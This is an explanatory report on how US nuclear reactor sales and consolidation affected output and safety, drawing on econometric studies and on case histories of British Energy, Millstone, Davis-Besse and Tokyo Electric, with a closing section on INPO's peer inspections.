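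Boeing's customers could do little to punish it themselves. Airbus already had years of orders to fill, so an airline that cancelled its MAX planes would have waited a long time for replacements, and most airlines kept their orders.

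## The sale and consolidation of US nuclear reactors

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities still ran every commercial reactor in the United States. According to Davis and Wolfram, 36 reactors passed to merchant owners between July 1999 and November 2002, and another 12 between 2004 and 2007.

State regulators wanted utilities to sell power stations of all kinds, because a company that owned both the grid and power stations could keep rivals out. The sales also raised money to repay utilities for investments they might never have recovered in a competitive market.

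At least 21 of the 48 reactors passed from a utility to another company in the same corporate group rather than to an outside buyer. In January 2001, for example, Exelon moved 14 reactors from its utilities in Chicago and Philadelphia to its generating business. The two utilities' parent companies had merged to form Exelon a few months earlier. At these plants, the change in how the owner earned its money probably mattered more than any change of owner.

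Reactors also became concentrated in larger fleets. The company running an average reactor ran fewer than three others in the mid-1990s and more than six others by the end of 2009. The three largest operators were Entergy, Exelon and NextEra.

### More electricity from the same reactors

Davis and Wolfram studied the monthly output of all 103 reactors from 1970 to 2009, which gave them 36,667 observations. They measured output as a percentage of what the reactor would produce if it ran at its original design capacity all month. The detailed figures here come from their 2011 working paper and may differ slightly from those in the 2012 journal article. Their main model is

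$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Sold}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \delta_i + \omega_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the output of reactor $i$ in month $t$, and $\text{Sold}_{it}$ is 1 once the reactor has been sold and 0 before. $X_{it}$ stands for the reactor's age. As in Rose's airline study, fixed effects give each reactor its own average ($\delta_i$) and remove anything that affected all reactors in the same month ($\omega_t$). The unexplained remainder is $\varepsilon_{it}$.

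The estimate of $\beta$ is 10.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 points. The estimated gain amounts to 42 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5bn. It was similar for reactors of different types and ages.

The two groups of reactors were not perfectly comparable. Half of the sold reactors were in the Northeast, while two-thirds of the unsold ones were in the South. But in every state except Michigan, either all of the reactors were sold or none were, and states decided this as part of wider electricity reforms, so companies did not pick the reactors that were easiest to improve. When Davis and Wolfram left out the whole Northeast, the estimate was 11.0 points.

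A more serious problem is that many of the sold reactors had performed unusually badly just before the sales. Ten reactors shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, after the NRC tightened its inspections, and companies later sold seven of them. Those seven might have recovered under any owner. Leaving out the ten reactors reduces the estimate to 8.2 points, and the lowest estimate from several such checks is 7.4. Davis and Wolfram prefer to include the long shutdowns, because an owner who bears the cost of a shutdown has more reason to prevent one.

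Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and also found a substantial increase in output. However, market prices can't be the only reason American reactors run well. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that they greatly outperform reactors in other rich countries, including countries that reformed their electricity markets earlier.

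### Fewer days out of service

A reactor can produce more by running on more days, running at higher power on the days it runs, or getting equipment that raises its maximum power. To see which had happened, Davis and Wolfram used the daily reports that every reactor sent to the NRC from 1999 to 2009.

Most of the gain came from reactors running about 14 more days a year after a sale. Outages were slightly less frequent and about six days shorter on average, compared with an overall average of 21 days. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, so the evidence that shorter outages mattered more than fewer outages is weak. Maximum power rose by about 2%, and there was no clear change in how hard the reactors ran while operating.

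Together these changes explain only about six of the ten points. The larger estimate comes from the longer monthly data, which include the sold reactors' poor performance in the 1980s and 1990s, so part of the gain came from those reactors catching up with the rest of the industry.

The gain was largest in May and November, when many reactors stop to refuel. Operators also do much of their maintenance during these stops, so a shorter stop could mean either better planning or less maintenance. Between the late 1990s and 2002, average employment fell by 18% at the six sold plants with data, compared with 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. The sold reactors' output kept rising throughout the 2000s, while output at the unsold ones barely changed. This suggests that the new owners weren't neglecting their plants, since neglect would be expected to cause more breakdowns in later years.

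### Market prices or larger fleets

The sales also created larger fleets, so some of the extra output might have come from consolidation instead of market prices. A company with many reactors can keep its own specialist refuelling crews, while a company with one reactor has to hire contractors every eighteen months or so. A larger fleet also lets a company spread good practice between plants. FirstEnergy, which took over three plants that had each worked in its own way, introduced a daily 7:30 a.m. conference call to discuss problems.

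Davis and Wolfram could partly separate the effects of sale and consolidation because the two did not always occur together. Some utilities merged without selling their reactors to a merchant company. Entergy bought reactors in the Northeast but also kept five in southern states that still regulated prices, so those five joined a larger fleet without becoming merchant plants. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points of design capacity, with standard errors in brackets.

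| Analysis | Gain from a sale | Gain from each other reactor or plant with the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sale only | 10.2 (2.0) | Not included |
| Sale and number of reactors | 7.8 (2.3) | 0.48 (0.28) per reactor |
| Unsold reactors only | Not applicable | 0.87 (0.34) per reactor |
| Sale and number of plants | 6.7 (2.1) | 0.95 (0.39) per plant |

When the model includes fleet size, the gain from a sale falls from 10.2 points to 7.8, so about three-quarters of the gain remains after allowing for consolidation. The estimate for fleet size is less certain, because it is statistically significant in the last two rows but not in the second. Davis and Wolfram conclude that larger fleets helped but explain only a small part of the overall improvement.

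The model also cannot show which part of a sale mattered, because reactors in these states got new pay arrangements, often new managers, and a new wholesale market within a few years of each other.

The gain from fleet size also isn't evidence that market power is beneficial, because fleet size measures how many reactors a company ran, not how much it could raise prices. The three largest companies had a third of nuclear capacity, but nuclear plants made up only a tenth of all US generating capacity, so their reactors were about 3% of the national total. Reactors are so cheap to run that an owner rarely gains by holding back their output to raise prices, unless it also has other power stations that would earn more. The estimates in the table are of output, so they don't show that larger fleets had fewer accidents or emergency shutdowns.

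### Safety at sold and unsold reactors

Hausman studied safety by comparing the change at sold reactors with the change at unsold ones. Suppose initiating events fell from 1.2 to 0.7 a year at sold reactors, and from 1.1 to 0.8 at unsold ones. The sold reactors improved by 0.5, but 0.3 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer events a year. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the sales. Hausman also allowed for differences between plants in technology and size.

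Hausman reports that all four of her measures improved after the sales. Sold reactors had fewer initiating events, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors were running more, which would normally create more opportunities for something to go wrong. Hausman calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but she found similar results with several versions of her model.

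Davis and Wolfram's scram figures show how large this uncertainty can be. They counted only automatic shutdowns, so that cautious crews weren't penalised for shutting a reactor down manually. There were 831 automatic scrams from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor each year. A sale was associated with about 30% fewer scrams. That estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09), but it does make an increase of more than 5% unlikely.

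A rough calculation shows why even a 30% reduction is hard to confirm. The comparison uses four counts: scrams at sold and unsold reactors, before and after the sales. If the 831 scrams were evenly divided, each count would be about 208. The standard error of the estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{208}} \approx 0.139.$$

An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.39 on the log scale (a 32% reduction), to have an 80% chance of being detected. In practice the data are even less informative, because most of the reactors changed hands early in the period, leaving few earlier months for comparison.

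Hausman's other measures also have weaknesses. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during outages, so a plant with shorter outages may have lower doses even if it is no more careful. Enforcement actions depend partly on what inspectors have been looking for. If the NRC had just forced some plants to fix long-standing problems, those plants might have had fewer violations afterwards regardless of who owned them.

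A different dataset also suggests an improvement. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, counted the reports that operators must send to the NRC when something goes wrong, such as a safety system failing or a plant breaking the limits in its licence. He found about 17% fewer reports at sold reactors than at comparable unsold ones between 1984 and 2020 (95% confidence interval about 1% to 30% fewer). But his model does not give each reactor its own average number of reports, so lasting differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Benson does not present the gap as the effect of the sales.

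### The dispute over initiating events

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined Hausman's result for initiating events and found several problems with the data and methods. After they corrected these problems, the estimated effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009.

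This weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer. By the end of 2007, most of the sold reactors had been selling power at market prices for at least five years. If that had made their owners much more careful, some of the improvement should have appeared by then. Davis and Wolfram's scram data end in 2009, so their result may depend on the same two years.

However, leaving out 2008 and 2009 makes any estimate less precise, and those years are a large share of the post-sale period for the 12 reactors that were not sold until 2004 to 2007. A result that is not significant without them could mean that the sales had no effect, or that the remaining data are too limited to detect a modest one. The criticism also applies only to initiating events, not to fires, enforcement actions or radiation doses. Hausman (2019) responded to Lei and Tsai's points in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the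 same volume of the journal.

None of these studies found that safety worsened, although the sold reactors ran more and at least some had fewer staff. This counts against the prediction that owners under competitive pressure would neglect safety so badly that accidents and violations soon increased. It doesn't rule out a small deterioration. If Lei and Tsai are right that the effect on initiating events is much smaller than earlier estimates suggested, the data may no longer exclude an increase of about 5%.

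### What an hour offline costs

Hausman explains her findings by arguing that an unsafe plant loses money. If the NRC orders a shutdown or a fault stops the plant, the owner has no electricity to sell. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that each extra hour of operation earns a typical plant about $120,000 in profit.

That figure assumes a plant with two reactors and a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts, selling power at $60 per megawatt-hour. The $120,000 is its revenue per hour. Fuel costs about $7 per megawatt-hour, which leaves about $106,000. Most other costs, such as staff, are the same whether or not the plant is running.

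For a single 1,000-megawatt reactor, the loss is $53,000 an hour, or about $1.27m a day. Suppose that overhauling a pump costs $2m and reduces by ten percentage points the chance of a breakdown that would stop the reactor for 21 days. The overhaul saves an average of

$$0.10 \times 21 \times \$1.27\text{m} \approx \$2.7\text{m},$$

so a merchant owner pays for it. A regulated utility had less reason to do so, because it could usually charge its customers for the replacement power. State regulators could refuse to allow this if the utility had run its reactor badly, but they rarely did. It was hard to tell bad management from bad luck, and they did not want to seem to be discouraging shutdowns for safety.

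The same prices can also discourage caution. If the overhaul meant stopping the reactor for three extra days, lost sales would raise the overhaul's cost to $5.8m, and the owner would rather risk a breakdown. According to Davis and Wolfram, the effect of market prices on safety therefore depends on whether an owner usually gets more output by being careful or by taking chances.

California faced this problem before the sales. In 1988 it began paying the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour, and the plant's output rose considerably. Consumer advocates warned that this would tempt the owner to put output before safety. According to Benson, the state responded by creating an independent committee to monitor the plant. The committee can investigate and hold public meetings, but it can't tell the owner what to do, because only the federal government regulates nuclear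 safety.

This mechanism depends on how much the owner would lose by shutting down, which makes it different from the claim that rich firms can afford to be safe. If the price of power fell to $25 per megawatt-hour, the pump overhaul would save only about $0.9m, and even an owner with plenty of cash would have no commercial reason to pay $2m for it. The mechanism doesn't require market power either. The merchant owners competed with other power stations and gained from reliability because they were exposed to market prices.

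### Where the incentive fails

Lost output gives owners a reason to prevent faults that stop the plant often enough to affect their income, but much less reason to prepare for a disaster. For example, if a higher flood wall removed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a flood destroying a plant worth $3bn to its owner, it would save the owner an average of only $300,000 a year, and it would not prevent any ordinary shutdowns. The owner is also liable for only part of the harm to the public, so Hausman accepts that private incentives are not enough.

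Backup equipment has a similar problem. An emergency generator produces no electricity for sale, and the reactor can physically keep running while the generator is broken. The owner loses output only if the rules require the reactor to shut down until the generator is repaired. Regulation therefore creates the commercial incentive to maintain much of the equipment that matters most in an emergency.

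The long shutdowns of the late 1990s show how strong that incentive can be. At the prices above, a year offline would cost the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $460m. Hausman says her explanation depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold if safety rules became less strict.

Owners' incentives still matter under strict rules. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen point out in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that safety varies widely between firms even in high-risk industries with strict standards.

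The incentive may also fail at a plant that is about to close. A repair that costs $2m and saves $500,000 a year pays for itself in four years, so an owner who expects to close the plant in two years has no financial reason to make it. Hausman warns that such an owner might skip some repairs, which would make inspections more important.

Some evidence suggests that reactors that closed had worse safety records. Benson found that reactors retired between 2000 and 2020 had filed 8.5% more safety reports than reactors still operating in 2021. But he compared their records over all the years he studied, not just the last few before they closed. The difference may only mean that troubled reactors are more likely to close.

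### Longer licensing reviews

Benson mainly asked whether closer regulatory scrutiny before a reactor opened made it safer afterwards. Under the old licensing system, a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. A 1971 court decision required the government to examine environmental effects more thoroughly. Reviews of operating licences took an average of 21 months for licences granted before the decision and 82 months for applications made after it.

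He compared 115 reactors using their monthly safety reports from 1984, when the NRC introduced standard rules for what operators had to report. He allowed for the reactor's age and size, the experience of the firms that designed and built it, the politics of the state, and whether a merchant company owned it. Reactors with longer operating-licence reviews filed fewer reports. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports, so a review 3.9 times as long would be associated with

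$$1 - 3.9^{-0.4} \approx 42\%$$

fewer. The result remained when he compared reactors of similar design, or those that had applied for a licence in the same year. In his alternative models, the reduction for each extra 1% of review time ranged from 0.27% to 0.51%.

On these estimates, a review that took 57% longer is associated with the same 17% reduction in reports as a sale to a merchant company. Benson does not claim that either relationship is causal. Reviews took place during construction, and some utilities slowed construction because they were short of money or expected less demand for electricity. A long review may reflect a slow project rather than a thorough regulator. Controlling for construction cost and total construction time changed the result little, which is some evidence against this explanation.

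Other kinds of scrutiny had no clear link with safety. Operators did not file fewer reports on a reactor if its construction permit had taken longer, if the state government had been more active in the process, or if the utility had amended its safety analysis more often. Benson suggests that operating-licence reviews may have mattered because they set detailed limits and procedures for a particular reactor, whereas construction-permit reviews dealt more with its general design. He also thinks amendments may have brought weak designs up to the standard of the others, which would have improved safety without giving those reactors better records than the rest.

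Most of the reported events were minor, so Benson's results, like Hausman's, provide little direct evidence about the risk of a meltdown. They also can't explain most of the industry's progress. By 2020 a typical reactor filed about 97% fewer reports than it had in 1984, a far larger change than he associates with either longer reviews or the sales.

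## Reactor operators under cost pressure and under monopoly

On average, the sale of US reactors did not visibly harm safety. But an average can hide one or two operators who neglect their plants, and a single neglected reactor could cause a disaster. Case histories show what managers at such plants decided, what pressure they were under and what the regulator knew.

### Four hazards in deregulated industries

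The NRC commissioned a study of such cases while the sales were still under way. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) examined US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power, all deregulated or privatised earlier. The researchers drew on more than 250 documents and on interviews with managers, safety regulators and union officials, according to *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001). They did no statistical analysis of their own. Because the NRC was mainly interested in possible harms, the report covers what went wrong in more depth than how often it happened.

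They concluded that deregulation need not harm safety, especially where a safety problem also costs the firm revenue. They cited the improved safety records of US airlines and railroads. At British reactors, they noted, managers told staff to finish all maintenance before restarting a reactor, even if that caused delay, because an unplanned shutdown later would cost more. But other changes may have hidden some harm from deregulation. In Britain, for example, subsidies supported nuclear power in the first years after privatisation.

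Four hazards appeared in more than one industry: financial pressure, mergers, heavier use of contractors and rapid staff cuts.

The evidence on financial pressure came from airlines and railroads, and was strongest for small and unprofitable companies. It does little to confirm Rose's results, because most of the airline evidence comes from Rose. The railroad evidence includes a 1983 study by Devra Golbe, which found that companies in better financial health had fewer accidents, most clearly among those losing money.

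Mergers can leave staff unsure whose procedures apply and who is responsible for what. Union Pacific had several fatal collisions within a few months in 1997, the year after it bought the Southern Pacific railroad, and federal inspectors found exhausted crews and poor supervision.

Dounreay, a nuclear research site in the north of Scotland, is the clearest example of the danger of relying on contractors. It belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body that had to operate commercially from 1986. As Bier and colleagues recount, the authority cut its staff from about 13,600 to 8,300 between 1988 and 1993 and lost most of its engineers. It then hired contractors to dismantle a reactor, and other contractors to manage the work. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, audited the site in 1997–98 and found that the authority no longer had the expertise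 to judge its contractors' work and had in effect given them control of safety.

### British Energy's staff cuts

The British government privatised its eight most modern nuclear power stations in 1996 as a single company, British Energy. Within three months, its English and Scottish operating subsidiaries began large staff cuts. A minister told Parliament that British Energy had cut just over 1,000 jobs by January 2000 (Hansard, 2000).

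The inspectorate audited both subsidiaries in 1999. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an anti-nuclear group, soon passed the inspectorate's report to the NRC while opposing the sale of a New Jersey reactor to a company that British Energy half owned.

The inspectors found that the subsidiaries had planned the cuts assuming the workload would fall. At the English subsidiary it did not fall, but the staff left anyway. Contractors, some of them former employees, filled the gaps, and supervising them added to the remaining staff's work. Many people worked long hours and did not report all their overtime. In each of several specialities the company depended on one expert, and it had never worked out the minimum expertise it needed.

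British Energy had a procedure to prevent this, but managers had weakened it. For example, someone who was supposed to stay until a trained replacement was ready could leave if the company promised to provide the training later. Managers sometimes signed the approval after the person had left.

The inspectors judged that some key safety areas had too few staff, and told the company to stop the cuts until it could show they were safe. The inspectors did not think the reactors were in immediate danger. Nuclear Engineering International's *the strategy of closure* puts the number of recommendations at 103.

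British Energy told Bier and colleagues that staffing at the power stations had hardly changed and that the cuts had mostly affected its central engineering teams. It said it had expected less work, partly because a plan to export reactors had stalled, but safety reviews of its older reactors took more effort than it had predicted. By the time this became clear, many employees had found other jobs, and the company felt bound by the severance terms it had agreed with them. This is a reasonable explanation for honoring those terms, but it doesn't justify agreeing to them before the work had decreased.

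The company was not short of money in 1999, the year of the audit, when it paid its shareholders a special dividend of £432m. The more likely explanation is that it saved money as soon as an engineer left, while losing that engineer's knowledge might cost it nothing for years. A worn pump, however, can stop a reactor within months, so the company had good reason to maintain its pumps.

The inspectorate had been following the staff cuts since 1997 and had refused to let the subsidiaries merge their safety-related engineering teams before the audit. It later added a condition to every British reactor licence requiring operators to assess the safety effects of major staff cuts before making them. The inspectorate intervened before any serious accident, using a power the NRC did not have.

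### British Energy's collapse

Three years after the audit, British Energy nearly went bankrupt. It was the country's largest electricity generator, supplying about a fifth of the power used in England and Wales and half of that used in Scotland. But according to the National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004), it could do little to stop wholesale prices from falling by about 40%. Its reactors could not easily vary their output to take advantage of short-term price changes. Its main rivals could make up for low wholesale prices because they also sold electricity directly to households, which rarely switched supplier.

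The company's costs did not fall with its revenue. It paid about £400m a year for fuel and reprocessing under contracts whose charges rose with retail prices. It could have coped with a 10% to 15% fall in the price of electricity. In 2002 its Torness station shut down unexpectedly, and by the end of August the company had only £78m in cash. In September the government lent it up to £410m to keep it running.

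Governments usually let failing companies close, but a reactor stays dangerous after it stops earning money. The National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006) explains that if British Energy had closed, there would not have been enough capacity elsewhere to take all its spent fuel. Staff would have had to keep fuel cool and contained in the reactors for many years. The inspectorate also worried that uncertainty would lower morale and drive staff away, and that it might not be able to regulate an insolvent company effectively. British Energy would still have held the licence, but fines would have had little effect because it already couldn't pay its debts.

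Advisers expected a rescue and an insolvency to cost taxpayers similar amounts, £1.4bn to £2.5bn and £1.2bn to £2.5bn respectively, and the government chose the rescue mainly because it seemed less risky. The government paid for some of British Energy's nuclear liabilities and underwrote the rest. By 2006 the company put the total at about £5.3bn. Shareholders lost 87% of the value of their shares. British Energy had never had to set aside cash for its spent fuel, and it kept paying dividends until July 2002 because it feared that a cut would make its share price collapse. Limited liability let the owners take out money that the company would later need to make its waste safe.

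It is less clear whether the crisis made the reactors more dangerous. No serious accident occurred. After agreeing the rescue, the company said its safety had slipped, according to Electricity Forum's *British Energy says safety slipped last year*. That fits the theory that firms in distress become less safe, but it is weak evidence.

The company had first warned the Department of Trade and Industry about its finances in spring 2000. The department had no right to see the company's accounts, suspected it of exaggerating its problems to win favours, and took its continued dividends as a sign that it was healthy. The Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Third Report* cites an earlier finding that the department had failed to establish a "credible overview" of the company's decline. Since the rescue, the department has had a right to the company's financial information.

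### Northeast Utilities and the Millstone plant

Managers at Northeast Utilities cut nuclear costs before competition arrived. The company was a price-regulated monopoly that supplied most of Connecticut and ran three reactors at Millstone, on the state's coast. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2005) describes how the company set out in the mid-1980s to become the cheapest supplier in New England, as the region prepared to deregulate its electricity markets. To do that, it had to spend less on its reactors, which were expensive.

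The strategy seemed to work for a decade. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, find that managers met many of their cost targets while taking on more and more nuclear risk. Earnings improved overall even as plant failures became more serious. According to a 1998 GAO report quoted by Bier and colleagues, managers put off maintenance and let a backlog of known problems grow because they expected competition.

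The NRC knew about some of these problems but was slow to act. George Galatis, an engineer, had complained that Millstone 1 broke its licence by moving all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once when it stopped to refuel. In 1995 the NRC's inspector general found that NRC staff had known about the practice without recognising it as a violation. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service and needed the NRC's approval to restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. Repairs cost several hundred million dollars, and the company suspended its dividend. In 1999 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included making false statements to the NRC.

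The threat of a shutdown did not make the company careful enough, even though it had three large reactors to lose. MacAvoy and Rosenthal ask whether executive pay was to blame, since it was tied to containing costs. Managers paid this way can gain from a strategy that harms the company. If a manager earns a bonus every year for cutting the maintenance budget, and the cuts lead to a shutdown after ten years, the manager has collected ten bonuses by then and may have left, while the shareholders pay for the shutdown.

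### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio came closer to an accident. The water that cools the reactor contains boric acid, and some of it had leaked through cracks in a tube that passes through the reactor's steel lid. In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was left to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the hole and other faults had created a 6-in-1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core over the preceding year.

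There had been warnings for years. During a refuelling stop in 2000, staff saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid but did not remove them all. Filters in the reactor building kept clogging with rust. Cutting openings in the structure around the lid would have made the lid easier to clean and inspect, but managers had repeatedly postponed this work since 1990. The company's own investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that the rules required.

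In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked operators of the reactors at greatest risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling stop. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The inspector general concluded that they agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Financial pressure on an operator can therefore weaken safety through the regulator's decisions as well as the operator's own.

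But employees of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary had also misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid. The subsidiary admitted this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28m. Bier and colleagues noted in 2001 that the NRC's authorised staff had fallen from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, and that deregulation would probably give the agency more work.

FirstEnergy was a profitable company in a state that had just opened its electricity market to competition. Ohio had capped the company's prices during the transition, so FirstEnergy could not raise them to cover the cost of a long shutdown. But its regulated utilities still owned the reactor and did not transfer it to the company's generating business until 2005. A study that compares reactors before and after sale would therefore count this as a failure at an unsold reactor.

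A careful inspection in 2000 would have been in FirstEnergy's own interest. A lost day at a 900-megawatt reactor costs about $1.1m at the prices used earlier for the pump overhaul, so if cleaning and inspecting the lid properly had taken five extra days, it would have cost about $5.7m. The damage closed the plant for two years and cost about $600m. The inspection would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by one percentage point. But many engineers believed that boric acid would dry into a harmless powder on the hot lid, so managers saw almost no risk to justify a delay that was certain.

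### Tokyo Electric

Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had far less competition. It had supplied the Tokyo region since 1951 at prices that covered its costs and allowed a return on its investments. From 2000, large customers could choose another supplier, but few did, and households couldn't until 2016. The company was usually profitable, although it lost money in the fiscal years ending in March 2008 and 2009, after an earthquake stopped its largest plant.

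In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that Tokyo Electric had apparently falsified inspection records in 29 cases from the late 1980s and 1990s, many of them to hide cracks in reactor parts. At one Fukushima reactor, staff had pumped air into the containment building during leak tests so that it would pass. The rules effectively required parts to be as good as new, so even a harmless crack could mean costly repairs and a long shutdown. Tokyo Electric had almost no competitors, but it still had a reason to keep its reactors running at the expense of safety.

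An inspector working for a contractor had told the government in 2000. Officials gave Tokyo Electric the inspector's name and took two years to make the case public. The company's president and chairman then resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors had stopped for checks.

The company's failure to prepare for a tsunami had far worse consequences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government reported its first conclusions to the International Atomic Energy Agency that June. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* summarises them: the plant's designers had relied on folklore and traces of past tsunamis instead of properly considering how often large earthquakes recur, and its backup power was not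 protected well enough.

The company had a more specific warning. In 2002 government seismologists concluded that an earthquake capable of causing a huge tsunami could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. In 2008 engineers working for Tokyo Electric calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site, where the reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. Executives asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not build a wall. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

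An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" in 2012 and accused the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric of collusion. It found that the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all power. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it did not think the warnings had been convincing enough to require them to act.

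In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012), Harvard law professor J. Mark Ramseyer argues that Tokyo Electric took such risks because limited liability meant it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Japanese law makes a reactor's owner liable without limit, but Tokyo Electric's shareholders could lose only the value of their shares, which was about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident. The government later put the cost of the disaster at more than ¥23 trillion.

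A rough calculation suggests that limited liability can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a sea wall cost ¥50bn, or ¥2.5bn a year at 5% interest, and would have prevented the disaster. Building it would have paid if the yearly chance of such a tsunami was at least

$$\frac{2.5}{3{,}400} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}360} \text{ for the shareholders,} \qquad \frac{2.5}{23{,}000} = \frac{1}{9{,}200} \text{ for society.}$$

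Limited liability would lead the company to make the wrong choice only if the risk was between these two figures. The seismologists' assessment implied a chance of about 6% in thirty years for any particular stretch of coast, or 1 in 500 a year. Shareholders who believed that would have wanted the wall despite their limited liability.

The executives either did not believe the estimate or thought acting on it would cost much more than the wall. In a statement read at a later criminal trial, a former manager said the company put off the work because its finances had worsened and it feared having to stop the plant. The executives denied this, and the courts acquitted them. If the manager was right, even a monopoly may take risks when it is short of money.

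Monopoly can't be the whole explanation either. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami about 13 metres high, but its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, was also a regional monopoly, with the same regulator and liability law. But it had built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because one of its engineers had insisted on preparing for a large tsunami.

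### How choosing disasters biases the evidence

Northeast Utilities and Tokyo Electric neglected safety even though they were monopolies, so a lack of competition is not enough to keep an operator careful. British Energy cut too many engineers after privatisation, but competition also gave it a reason to maintain its equipment better. All four companies were profitable during much of the time in which their problems developed, so profit did not guarantee safety either.

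The cases can't show which kind of owner is more dangerous, because they were chosen from failures. Suppose that 90 of 100 reactors belong to profitable companies and have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, while the other 10 belong to struggling companies and have a 2% chance. The profitable companies would average 0.9 serious failures a year and the struggling ones 0.2. More than 80% of the failures would happen at profitable companies, even though a reactor owned by a struggling company is twice as likely to fail.

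Investigations also bias the evidence. After a disaster, investigators read years of memos and usually find a postponed repair or an ignored warning. Nobody searches the files of a plant that had no accident as thoroughly, though they may contain as many such lapses. Managers at Davis-Besse put production first, but we can't tell how much this raised the risk without knowing how many other managers did the same without a hole forming in the reactor lid.

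## How reactor operators inspect and discipline one another

A serious accident at one reactor can cost the owners of every other reactor a lot of money, because the public and the government may turn against nuclear power as a whole. In the years after the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped, including those of companies that had nothing to do with it. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Since 1979, US reactor operators have had a shared body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that inspects their plants, rates them and puts pressure on the managers of the worst ones.

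### Why the industry founded INPO

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the signs at first but found the leak in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Nobody had warned the operators there about the earlier event, and they made the same mistake. They misread the signs for more than two hours, too long to save the core.

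The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a non-profit company, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, found that officials remembered each utility of that time as an "island unto itself".

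### Who pays for it and who runs it

Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. There were 26 in 2011 and 22 by January 2025, the date of INPO's description of itself in the NRC's 2026 national report. INPO has a budget of about $110m a year, mostly from members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has. That is roughly $1.2m for each of about 95 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about that much by standing idle for a day, at the prices used earlier for the pump overhaul.

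INPO has about 375 staff, including about 70 on loan from other organisations, mostly for 18 to 24 months. Members also lend it several hundred people a year for single inspections. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually can't do, so it can more easily hire people who know how to run a reactor.

INPO's board, which approves its budget, consists of INPO's chief executive and chief executives of the member companies it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as academics and executives from other industries, advises the board but can't overrule it.

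### How an evaluation works

In 2011, according to the oil spill commission, INPO evaluated every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president.

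On site, the INPO team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups, shutdowns and drills. It also examined maintenance, engineering, training and how managers responded to problems. The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem the team found, and INPO followed up. INPO's teams compare a plant with the best practice they know of, whereas NRC inspectors check whether it obeys the law.

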